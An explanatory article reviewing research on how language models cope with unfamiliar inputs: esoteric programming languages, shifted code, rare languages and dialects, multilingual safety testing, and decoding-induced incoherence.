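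Tools didn't help every agent this much. Even with them, Kimi K2.5 solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems. The six agents scored within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in popular Python projects, but their averages in the esoteric languages were up to 88.4 points apart. Scores on familiar code can therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will handle an unfamiliar language.

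### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The best agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves, because even adding two integers, the fourth problem, takes many steps. Brainfuck reads the digit 5 as character code 53, and a cell can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. The program has to convert each digit, handle minus signs, carry from one digit to the next and turn the result back into characters.

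Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, but the program failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. Nothing in the prompt suggested this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

Opus's Python code named the cells and tracked the pointer. To copy a number, it called a function that worked out the moves and produced a Brainfuck string such as `[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]`. If the resulting program failed a test, Opus could correct the Python and regenerate the Brainfuck. It also reused these functions in later problems, so each new problem needed less work.

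With this approach, the agent does most of the work in a language it knows well. It still has to learn exactly what each Brainfuck command does, or its functions will produce faulty code. But it only has to write short fragments of Brainfuck, which it can test separately. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is good evidence that it understood the rules of the language, but not that it could write long Brainfuck programs directly.

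Sharma and colleagues tested this by requiring the two best agents to write the code themselves. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

The generators clearly helped, and it made little difference which familiar language the agent used. But the ban also removed the shell, which agents use to run commands. Without it, an agent can't write a script to check its answers or try many inputs at once. Some of the drop could come from losing this ability rather than from losing the generators.

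Even when banned from using generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most five in EsoLang-Bench. Working in files over a long session, with several submissions per problem, therefore seems to help a great deal.

Sharma and colleagues write in their web summary that the ban barely affected scores in Whitespace and Shakespeare because agents already solved problems in those languages without a generator. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes Opus building a Whitespace generator before attempting the first problem and warns that ordinary text editors tend to corrupt Whitespace programs. The explanation is more plausible for Shakespeare, whose programs are readable text.

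### Why advice did not transfer

Weaker agents might fail only because they never think of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store large numbers one digit per cell, test unusual inputs and correct the generator instead of patching its output. In another version of the test, the agents also received a small library of working code. Neither version included solutions to any of the problems.

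| Agent and language | Neither | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made little difference because the agents could not carry it out reliably. They generally accepted the plan, but their generators produced incorrect Brainfuck, or they skipped important tests or edited the output by hand. The library contained working functions for moving the pointer, copying cells and doing arithmetic. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could build on these, while Haiku mostly couldn't.

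This explanation fits Brainfuck better than Befunge-98. The Befunge-98 library was a simulator for running programs. It had no functions for generating them, and the agents already had an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to solving 64. Perhaps having the simulator as an ordinary Python file made testing easier or helped the agent understand the rules, but we can't tell which from the experiment. The Brainfuck library also came with notes that Opus had written, so the agents received more than code.

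More test runs did not replace this kind of help. When Sharma and colleagues removed the limit of three local runs per problem, Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Haiku stayed near the bottom because it didn't use the feedback to write better programs.

### How much of the gap is unfamiliarity?

Esoteric languages are often hard on purpose. According to *A Brief Introduction to Esoteric Languages*, the inventor of FALSE, a 1993 language, wanted a tiny compiler and code that was very hard to understand, and Brainfuck took both goals further. Someone with years of practice in Brainfuck would still find it slower to write than Python. The gap between 100% in Python and 6.2% in Brainfuck therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and the difficulty of the language.

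Length alone could account for many failures. If a model got one character in 10,000 wrong and any mistake broke the program, it would write a 24,500-character program correctly only about 9% of the time, however well it knew the language. Shorter solutions may exist, but for the same reason, a model is more likely to fail in any language that needs thousands of symbols for a simple task.

Sharma and Chopra respond that difficulty alone does not reduce models' scores to single digits, since models have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and discovered new algorithms. These achievements show that models can solve hard problems in familiar notation, but they don't address the objection that the notation here makes easy problems laborious.

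The comparison with Rust is more relevant. Models do well in Rust, although it is less common than Python. But unlike Brainfuck, Rust has variables, functions and a lot of public code, so the two languages differ in both difficulty and familiarity.

The agent results suggest that a language's difficulty matters a lot and that rarity isn't the main cause of failure. The six agents did worst in Brainfuck, even though it has by far the most repositories of the four languages. They averaged 35% in Brainfuck, 48% in both Befunge-98 and Shakespeare, and 84% in Whitespace. Whitespace has built-in commands for arithmetic and for reading and printing numbers, so it is a fairly ordinary language once a script handles the invisible characters. Even Haiku solved 81% of the Whitespace problems.

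This comparison can't rule out an effect of unfamiliarity, because all four languages are rare. We also don't know exactly how rare they are. Python has about 340 times as many tagged repositories as Brainfuck, but Sharma and colleagues put the ratio at about 100,000 by counting file extensions in a large collection of public code. The tag count may overstate the amount of Brainfuck, because a repository tagged "brainfuck" can hold an interpreter written in another language and very little Brainfuck.

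One of EsoLang-Bench's creators solved most of the problems in all five languages using only the documentation and an interpreter. The documentation was therefore sufficient for a person who could test and revise freely. Models answering a zero-shot prompt could not test or revise their code, so their failure does not show that they were unable to learn the languages.

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that separating the effects of familiarity and complexity would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could invent several small languages of equal complexity and include different amounts of each in a model's training data. Any difference in scores would then come from familiarity.

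### Rare languages with practical uses

Practical languages avoid part of the problem because they were designed to be usable. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on one such language, FORM, which is used for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model produced a valid program on one set of tasks, including GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion parameters.

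The same model completed 41% of the tasks in another set that relied less on constructions specific to FORM. The difference shows how much a score can depend on the choice of tasks. The larger models must have learned part of the language, since nobody could write valid FORM without having seen some, though the paper concludes from the near-zero scores that FORM is almost absent from training data.

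A person who had never seen FORM would also score zero without a manual, so this test measures what a model already knows. EsoLang-Bench comes closer to measuring what a model can learn from the prompt, because it supplies documentation.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) directly studied how models learn an unfamiliar language, using Cangjie, a programming language from Huawei. Its agent could look through the documentation, write small test programs and run them. It did significantly better than models with extra training on the language and models that received relevant passages of documentation automatically. As in the Brainfuck results, agents benefited from being able to experiment. However, the study covers only one language, and the agent's method depends on good documentation and a working compiler, which a company's internal language may not have.

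### Smaller changes in ordinary code

Most programmers are more likely to give a model familiar languages with unfamiliar names, libraries or project structures than to ask for Brainfuck. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes. They trained five models on particular tasks, then tested them on code similar to the training code and on shifted code.

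Three of the data sets involve sorting programs into categories, which allows a direct comparison of four shifts using the same measure:

| Shift | What differs from the training programs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Names and other words in the code | 1.7 to 11.0 points lower |
| Syntax | Structure of the code | From 15.7 points lower to 2.1 higher |
| User | Who wrote the code | From 0.4 points lower to 1.2 higher |
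| Time | When they wrote it | 1.1 to 1.6 points higher |

Changing the tokens hurt performance far more in code search, where a model has to find the program that matches an English description. Shi and colleagues scored each search 1 if the right program came first, one half if it came second, and so on, then averaged the scores. For Python, the average fell by 0.30 to 0.41. Matching words in the description with names in the code would explain the drop, if that is how the models searched. Renaming a function from `sort_dates` to `f1` removes a useful clue without changing what the function does.

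Changing the programming language had the largest effect. When translating between Java and C#, the models produced the exact reference translation at least 64 percentage points less often. Exact matching is a very strict measure, so this drop isn't comparable with the losses in accuracy. The data also cover both directions of translation. If a model trained to translate Java into C# was then tested on translating C# into Java, the task changed along with the input, and near-total failure would not be surprising.

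Shi and colleagues found that token and language shifts were the most harmful, user and time shifts were generally mild, and the effect of syntax shifts depended on the data set. All five models they tested, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, date from 2021 or earlier, are tiny by current standards and were trained for one narrow task at a time. A current model may be able to work out what `f1` does by reading it. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which shifts to test first, but the sizes of the performance drops probably don't carry over to current models.

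Their evidence on new library versions is especially thin. On 134 tasks that required updated functions, CodeT5 solved about eight fewer than on its ordinary test, while PLBART solved about three more. New versions can also cause concept shift. If an update renames the function `load` to `read`, the correct answer to "How do I open a file with this library?" changes, and a model trained before the update will give the old one. If the prompt names the new version, the input is new and the problem becomes covariate shift, but the model still needs the new documentation to answer correctly.

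A private repository can be unfamiliar even if all of it is in Python, because a company's code has its own functions, settings and rules. The small effect of user shift suggests that another programmer's style is only a minor obstacle. High scores on SWE-Bench Verified are weak evidence that models can handle private code, because the benchmark's projects are public and popular, and models may have trained on them. Sharma and colleagues cite tests by Convex, a platform for building apps, in which models broke platform-specific rules. But an agent working in a private repository can read the files and run the tests, and similar access helped in Cangjie.

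The syntax of XML and other markup is usually familiar to a model, because web training data contains plenty of it, but the tag names may be unfamiliar. XML labels each piece of data with a named tag. A hospital's own format might store a drug dose under a tag called `q7` and the patient's weight under `q8`. A model could close every tag correctly but swap the two numbers, which would be a logic failure rather than a syntax failure. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Software that checks the file's structure would accept the swapped numbers, so someone would have to compare the fields with the hospital's documentation to find the mistake.

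## Unfamiliar human languages

Most human languages are related to others, so a model can sometimes read one that rarely appears in its training data. Aranese, a variety of Occitan from a valley in the Spanish Pyrenees, has little text online, but many of its words resemble Spanish, Catalan or French ones. Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, also uses the Latin alphabet but is only distantly related to any language with much text online.

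*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well models predict text in rare languages and how well they translate it. Qwen3 8B Base, a pretrained model without post-training, had an average perplexity of 290 in Aranese and 297 in Jinghpaw, compared with 13 in German. Its translations into English scored 19.5 for Aranese, 3.6 for Jinghpaw and 36.9 for German on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The model predicted both rare languages very poorly but translated Aranese much better than Jinghpaw. A few very unpredictable sentences can inflate an average perplexity, so the near tie is only approximate, but all three models in the translation test did far better on Aranese.

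Cross-lingual transfer is the use of what a model learned in one language to handle another. Shared words are its most obvious source. Related grammar also helps, because a model can use the patterns of Spanish verbs and articles to approximate their Aranese counterparts. Models also represent similar meanings in partly similar ways across languages, so a model only has to link a new word to a concept it already represents.

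Translating a rarely seen language such as Aranese is a case of covariate shift, because the correct translation of a sentence does not depend on how much of the language the model has seen. Words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning are the exception. "Largo" means "long" in Spanish and "wide" in Italian, so in a short fragment it is as ambiguous as "MS" in a clinical note.

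### Do models work through English?

One popular view is that a model translates other languages into English internally, solves the task and translates the answer back. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, a tool that turns a middle layer's internal state into next-token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues used it to show that Llama 2 tends to favour English words in its middle layers even when neither the input nor the output is English. About 89% of Llama 2's training data was English, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025).

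The result depends partly on the tool. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three tools to the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens showed the most English. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before decoding it, gave more weight to the languages in the task. So did a third method, which compares an internal state with the typical states for each language. In the two models with public checkpoints, this third method and the decoding method rarely identified the same main language at any stage of training.

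There is no correct answer to check these tools against, and each has its own bias. The logit lens uses the model's output vocabulary, which favours English. The comparison method learns from states labelled by input language, so it may be biased towards finding that language. Still, Bayazit and colleagues consistently found English to be a weaker competitor in Aya-23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual, than in Llama 2.

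Languages other than English also appear in the middle layers. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to find correct answers in these layers during a word-translation task. English made up 48.5% of these answers in Llama 3.1 8B and 30.7% in Aya-23 8B. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages, those with plenty of training text.

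The evidence that models rely on English is stronger for the reasoning they write out. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that models almost always reason in English, even when they answer in another language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that removing the English step from AI agents' reasoning made their behaviour less consistent between languages, especially in models that relied more on English. Two models ignored more than 99% of direct instructions to reason in the language of the task. More consistent behaviour isn't necessarily more accurate, and written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model.

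In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. This is hard to explain if models process every language through English. Translation errors could account for some of the gap, but the result also suggests that models retrieve some facts more easily in the language in which they learned them.

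This evidence fits a shared space dominated by English better than a strict translation into English and back. The sharing is weaker for rare languages. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), internal states closely matched those for English in high-resource languages, but less closely in low-resource ones. Sakajo and colleagues found that in the middle layers of two multilingual models, the average states for all seven other languages, including Jinghpaw, were similar to those for English. But when they measured how the tokens in a sentence relate to one another, the three low-resource languages differed from the others. Average states can be similar even when a model has recognised a sentence's topic but not who did what to whom.

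### Knowing the answer but not the word

A model may understand a question in a rare language but be unable to write the answer in it. Bafna and colleagues tried to separate these two failures by asking models to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. If the right meaning appeared in any language other than the source at a middle layer, they counted the model as having solved the task. If the final answer was still wrong, they blamed translation into the target language. The share of failures due to translation is therefore roughly

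(accuracy in the middle layers − final accuracy) / (1 − final accuracy).

For example, if a model finds the right meaning for 80% of words but writes the right word for only 40%, translation accounts for 40/60, or two-thirds, of its failures.

Translation caused more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. It caused 91% of Llama's failures from Spanish into Marathi. The pattern changed when the source language was unfamiliar. Aya-23 found the right meaning for 85% of Spanish words but only 25% of Telugu words, so with Telugu it usually failed before the translation step.

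This method probably overstates how much the models understood. It counts a correct word in any of many languages at any of several middle layers, whereas the final answer has to be in one particular language. Single words are also much simpler than sentences. Still, a 70-billion-parameter model found the right meaning about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one but wrote the right word more often, which suggests that the two abilities can improve separately.

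### Artificial languages at controlled distances

Real languages differ from each other in many ways at once and may appear in the training data, so it is hard to tell which differences hurt a model's performance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) avoided both problems by creating artificial relatives of Hindi, Indonesian, Arabic, German, French, Spanish and English. They used these to test BLOOMZ-7B1, an open multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters.

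They made four kinds of change:

| Change | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Swaps a letter for one with a similar sound wherever it has the same neighbours | Spanish "programando" becomes "programendo" |
| Suffix | Alters common word endings | Hindi "dekhne" becomes "dekhnai" |
| Function word | Respells grammatical words such as "this" and "for" | Indonesian "untuk" becomes "antuk" |
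| Content word | Replaces a noun, verb or other content word with an invented one | German "befördert" becomes "veraumoden" |

A setting between 0 and 1 controls how likely the program is to change each letter pattern, suffix or word. If the program changes one, it makes the same change throughout the text, as in a real language.

The model had to translate into English, choose the better of two endings for a story, and judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To compare these tasks, Bafna and colleagues measured how much of the model's advantage over chance disappeared:

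degradation = (clean score − shifted score) / (clean score − chance score).

Suppose a model scores 53% on the three-way task in ordinary Hindi and 43% in an artificial relative of Hindi. Chance is 33%, so the model loses 10 of its 20 points above chance, a degradation of 50%. The raw drop of 10 points understates the damage. For translation, the chance score is zero, so degradation is the proportion of the score that is lost.

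Average degradation rose roughly linearly with the amount of change. At the same setting, changing content words did more damage than changing function words. Altering every suffix on the list removed only 50–70% of the model's advantage on average, so it could still get a lot of information from the stems. Sound changes caused a steep decline, but their slope isn't directly comparable with the others because each altered letter pattern can affect many words.

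The performance a model loses on a real language also depends on how many changes of each kind the language has. Bafna and colleagues estimated these amounts for 19 related languages and dialects, including Awadhi, Danish and Moroccan Arabic. Even very close relatives had many different function words, while often less than 20% of their content words were unrelated. A language has a limited number of function words, so teaching a model the correspondences could recover some of the loss with little effort.

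Results for the real languages generally followed the same trends, but some were better than expected from the artificial languages. A model may recognize an Occitan word from Spanish even if French has a different one. It may also have been trained on the supposedly unseen language, which can't happen with an invented one. BLOOMZ scored 4 BLEU points higher on Galician than on Spanish, which made Bafna and colleagues suspect that Galician test data had leaked into its training data.

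The straight line describes averages, but results for single sentences were unpredictable. In one German example, the program changed four of nine words, including the main verb, and BLOOMZ still produced "The satellite was sent into orbit by a rocket", which is nearly right. Translations of other sentences failed after much smaller changes. Results were also more erratic for story endings and the three-way task than for translation, because the answer can depend on one or two words. In the three-way task, results depended heavily on whether the program had altered the words used as answer labels, which has little to do with understanding the sentences.

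The artificial languages omit some important differences. They keep the original word order, and no existing word takes on a new meaning.

### Seventy Awadhi sentences

Awadhi is a close relative of Hindi with millions of speakers in northern India. Bafna and colleagues examined BLOOMZ's English translations of 70 Awadhi sentences by hand:

| Result | Sentences | Differences from Hindi that caused the problem |
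|---|---|---|
| Correct or nearly correct | 27 | – |
| Partly correct | 17 | Suffixes 7, suffixes and function words together 7, content words 2, sounds 1 |
| Garbled | 5 | Suffixes and function words together 5 |
| Broke down | 19 | Suffixes and function words together 16, content words 3 |
| Added false content | 2 | Function words 2 |

Suffix differences alone never caused anything worse than a partly correct translation, usually one with the wrong tense or person. Suffix and function-word differences together accounted for 21 of the 26 worst translations. Bafna and colleagues report that the model handled many such changes but tended to fail when several fell close together. This makes sense if the model uses familiar words to interpret the words around them, since a cluster of changes leaves fewer familiar words nearby.

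However, the table counts differences only in the failed sentences. If the 27 successful sentences had just as many clusters, clusters would not explain the failures well. The sample is also small and covers one language pair and one model.

BLOOMZ-7B1 was already a weak model in 2024. It scored close to chance or worse on several standard tests in many languages, so Bafna and colleagues left those tests out. The slopes and error counts should not be applied to current models, which were trained on far more text that may well include Awadhi.

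### Rare languages and newer models

Skorobogat and colleagues tested newer models by having them translate English texts through a chain of four languages and back. The African chain went through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the result with the original and deducted points for errors. A text needed at least 80 of 100 points to pass, so a single critical error failed it.

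| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5% | 82.0% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 80.0% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 76.3% | 56.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

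The South American chain went through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Since all of these models handle Portuguese and Spanish well, most of the damage probably came from Quechua and Guarani.

The chains magnify small weaknesses because each text goes through five translations. If each translation independently had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed for only 59% of texts. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 59% on the two low-resource chains, so a single translation may be much more reliable than the table suggests. The weaker models scored only a few per cent, so even their single translations are probably unreliable.

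The test also can't separate understanding from generation, because a model can lose meaning when it writes Guarani or when it reads it back. Skorobogat and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between their test and users' ratings of models, but they covered only six model versions and seven high-resource languages. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the test works for Quechua.

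With reasoning, DeepSeek's average in the low-resource chains rose from 1.0% to 7.2%, while Gemma 4's fell from 32.0% to 27.2%. Reasoning can help a model rule out unlikely readings, but it can't help the model recall a Guarani word it never learned.

Most multilingual benchmarks ask for short answers, so they mainly test abilities other than language. Skorobogat and colleagues examined a reasoning model's errors on translated mathematics problems and found that those in French, Russian and Thai were all reasoning mistakes, not misunderstandings of the questions. *IndicParam* (2025), which covers low-resource languages of India, separates knowledge questions from questions about the language itself. Gemini 2.5 averaged 58% on knowledge and 70% on language, GPT-5 55% and 53%, and Claude 4.5 44% and 50%. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 was mostly in language, which a single overall score would not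 show.

### Distance or scarcity of data?

A language can be difficult for a model because it differs from the languages the model knows or because there is little text in it, and these two causes are hard to separate. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, translated 1,000 English sentences into other languages and back, using GPT-4 for 88 languages and Llama 2 for 26. More data and less distance from English were both associated with better results, and distance mattered less for languages with more data. With Llama 2, being one standard deviation further from English lowered a language's BLEU score by about 5 points if it had an average amount of data, but by only about 3 points if it had one standard deviation more data than average.

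Both models are now old. The data figures for GPT-4 came from GPT-3 because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's. Every translation also began and ended in English, which gives languages close to English an advantage.

Comprehension tests complicate the idea that English is always best. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, asked people and models questions about short texts in 12 languages. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. These are five of the languages:

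| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

All three models did worst in Japanese, which has far more text online than Catalan, so scarcity of text can't be the whole explanation. The models tended to do better in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish. But Moskvina and colleagues chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that models did well in it, so the relationship may look stronger than it is. Script also seemed to matter, since the number of speakers made more difference among languages with non-Latin scripts. Comparisons between languages also depend on the translated questions being equally difficult, although people's high scores in Japanese suggest that those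 questions were clear.

Data scarcity matters more for knowledge about a language. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen et al., 2026) tested models on documented features of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. GPT-4o was right 36.7% of the time, and no model did better than always giving the most common answer for each feature. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than the language's family or location. The questions test recall, and a model might be able to use a grammatical pattern it can't describe.

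### Dialects and romanised text

Models can make mistakes on a dialect even when it looks familiar overall. Badhe and colleagues cite ReDial, a benchmark on which models often failed reasoning problems in African American English that they reliably solved in standard English. The failures came from the wording, since the problems were otherwise the same.

Many people also write their language in Latin letters because these are easier to type. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested seven models on Bangla dialects in Bangla and Latin script, and the models scored lower on romanised text in every comparison. On chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale, a Gemini model scored 62.1 with Bangla script and 57.8 with romanised text, while a Mistral model scored 29.4 and 23.2.

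Heavy splitting by the tokeniser doesn't seem to be the cause, since the romanised text used fewer tokens overall. Romanisation may lose information, because one Latin spelling can stand for several Bangla spellings. A program that converted the text back to Bangla script got roughly 14–21% of characters wrong, and Gemini's score fell further, to 55.6, when it read this output instead of the romanised text.

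The effect is less clear when people mix English with another language. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) compared scripts in questions that mixed English with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu, and found no consistent advantage for either. The English words may provide enough context to make up for ambiguous spellings.

Two other results seem to conflict. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) found that the accuracy of 17 models fell steadily as romanised instructions became more mixed. But *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) found that mixing English into questions raised accuracy by 10–20%, while changing the script alone helped much less. Both could be right if the effect of mixing depends on the original language. Adding English to a question in a low-resource language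 gives the model more familiar words, whereas adding romanised Hindi or Gujarati to an English instruction leaves it with fewer.

### Safety training in fewer languages

A model can learn a language from web text that nobody selected for that purpose. Safety training takes more deliberate work because it needs examples of when to help and when to decline, and reviewers who can read the answers, so it may cover fewer languages than the model can use.

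In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes and similar bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The paper does not identify which results belong to which model. Human reviewers judged an average of 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's acceptable. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. On privacy, though, English was 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

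Some of the gap may reflect poor language skills rather than missing safety training, because responses were judged on relevance as well as safety. Incoherent answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and in eight of the ten languages the models sometimes mixed in another language. Both models are old, and most of the results come from a single run, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

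Developers often use another model to judge safety tests, which adds a second source of error. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 19% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Vij and colleagues recommend human oversight and prompts adapted to each culture, since a literal translation can refer to people or laws that make no sense locally.

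### Continued pretraining on a new language

Developers can improve a model's knowledge of a language by continuing its pretraining on text in that language. Sakajo and colleagues measured the effects by comparing Qwen3 8B Base with Qwen3 Swallow, a version with further training on Japanese. Lower perplexity is better:

| Language | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 17.8 | 14.1 | −20% |
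| English | 31.6 | 28.2 | −11% |
| German | 13.4 | 14.8 | +11% |
| Indonesian | 14.6 | 16.4 | +12% |
| Chinese | 51.0 | 91.0 | +79% |
| Aranese | 290 | 306 | +6% |
| Guarani | 434 | 504 | +16% |
| Jinghpaw | 297 | 325 | +9% |

The model improved in Japanese and English but became worse at predicting all six other languages. Perplexity may have risen so much for Chinese because Japanese shares many of its characters, so the model now predicts Japanese text after them. As with Aranese, a few very unpredictable sentences could also exaggerate the change. Perplexity doesn't measure how much the model's answers in Chinese worsened, but a developer who tested only Japanese and English would have missed the problem.

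Including text from other languages in the further training should limit such losses, but leaves less of the training budget for the new language. The type of text also matters. *Indi-RomCoM* found that pretraining on native-script text did not fix the problems with romanised, mixed-language instructions, and concluded that models need examples of that style of writing.

Continued pretraining is also hardest to use for languages with almost no text. For dialects, developers can generate text. *DialUp!* (2025) uses the artificial-language method to turn translated sentences in a major language into many invented dialects, then trains a model on them to help it handle real ones. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) applies a similar idea to continued pretraining for German, Italian and Arabic dialects, and reports that artificial changes broadly reproduce how dialect spellings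 alter tokenisation. Neither approach can supply the vocabulary of a language like Jinghpaw, because no program can derive its words from English or Chinese. For such a language, a dictionary or grammar book in the prompt may be more practical.

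## How generated text becomes incoherent

A model trained on almost no Jinghpaw still outputs something when a user asks for a Jinghpaw sentence. At each step, it calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. A sensible token often gets most of the probability when the input is familiar, but when it is unfamiliar, the model may spread the probability over many tokens or put most of it on a wrong one. A program then picks a token, and the model continues from it.

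Two common settings affect the choice. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the program favours the leading tokens. If z is a token's logit,

p(token) = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens).

A low temperature increases the differences between tokens' probabilities, and a high one reduces them. Nucleus sampling then keeps the fewest most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, and picks randomly from them.

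Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, give a toy example with five possible tokens after "the quick brown" and a threshold of 0.75. These are the chances of picking each one:

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 100% | 66% | 42% |
| dog | 0.20 | 0% | 22% | 24% |
| cube | −0.10 | 0% | 12% | 18% |
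| 狐狸 (Chinese for "fox") | −0.20 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| after | −0.30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the program switches to Chinese about one time in six, although the model considers "fox" the best choice.

Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 answers that Cohere's Command R model wrote in Chinese and found nine places where it switched to English. The nucleus contained an average of 3.6 tokens at those places and 1.6 elsewhere. In one case, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token but had a 22% chance of being picked. A flat distribution makes a bad token more likely to be picked, but it isn't always a sign of ignorance, because many sentences can continue in several good ways. Nine switches are also a small sample.

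### Five kinds of failure

Bad output can take several forms:

- Fluent but unrelated text. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English translation model on medical text. Given a German sentence meaning "So hearken not to those who deny", it wrote "Do not drive or use machines."
- Repetition. In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues published an example in which GPT-2, continuing a news story about unicorns, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.
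- Off-target output, or text in a language other than the one requested. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that ChatGPT, when translating very low-resource languages such as Javanese and Sundanese, occasionally wrote in a related language instead.
- Garbled syntax. After a string of random words, a small model tested by He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, continued with "in New Canterbury City thousands more."
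- Copying the input. Another version of Wang and Sennrich's model translated the sentence about deniers as "Do not apply to dleugner", copying most of the German word "Ableugner".

A reader who knows no German can see that something is wrong with the copied word "dleugner", but the medical warning about machines looks like a good translation. Wang and Sennrich preferred the version with "dleugner" because it was at least an attempt to translate the source, even though their human raters found it less fluent. Making output more fluent can therefore hide an error without correcting it. A model can make both kinds of error on the same material, as BLOOMZ did in its Awadhi translations.

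### Self-induced shift

During pretraining, a model predicts each token in existing text, most of it written by people. The model is always given the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else, which is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it continues its own output, including any mistakes. This difference between training and use is called self-induced shift, or exposure bias.

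Generated text can become incoherent through a form of covariate shift in which the model's own output changes the distribution of its inputs. This can happen even with a familiar prompt, but an unfamiliar one makes it worse because the model is more likely to make a mistake early on.

The medical warning shows how one mistake can lead to the next. "Do not" is a reasonable start to the translation. But once the model adds "drive", the phrase "or use machines" becomes very likely in medical text, whatever the German sentence says.

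### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell studied this problem in programs that learn by copying an expert (*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, 2010). One of their test programs learned to steer a car in a racing game. If the expert always stays on the road, the training data contain no examples of getting back onto it, so a small steering error can lead the program into situations it was not trained on.

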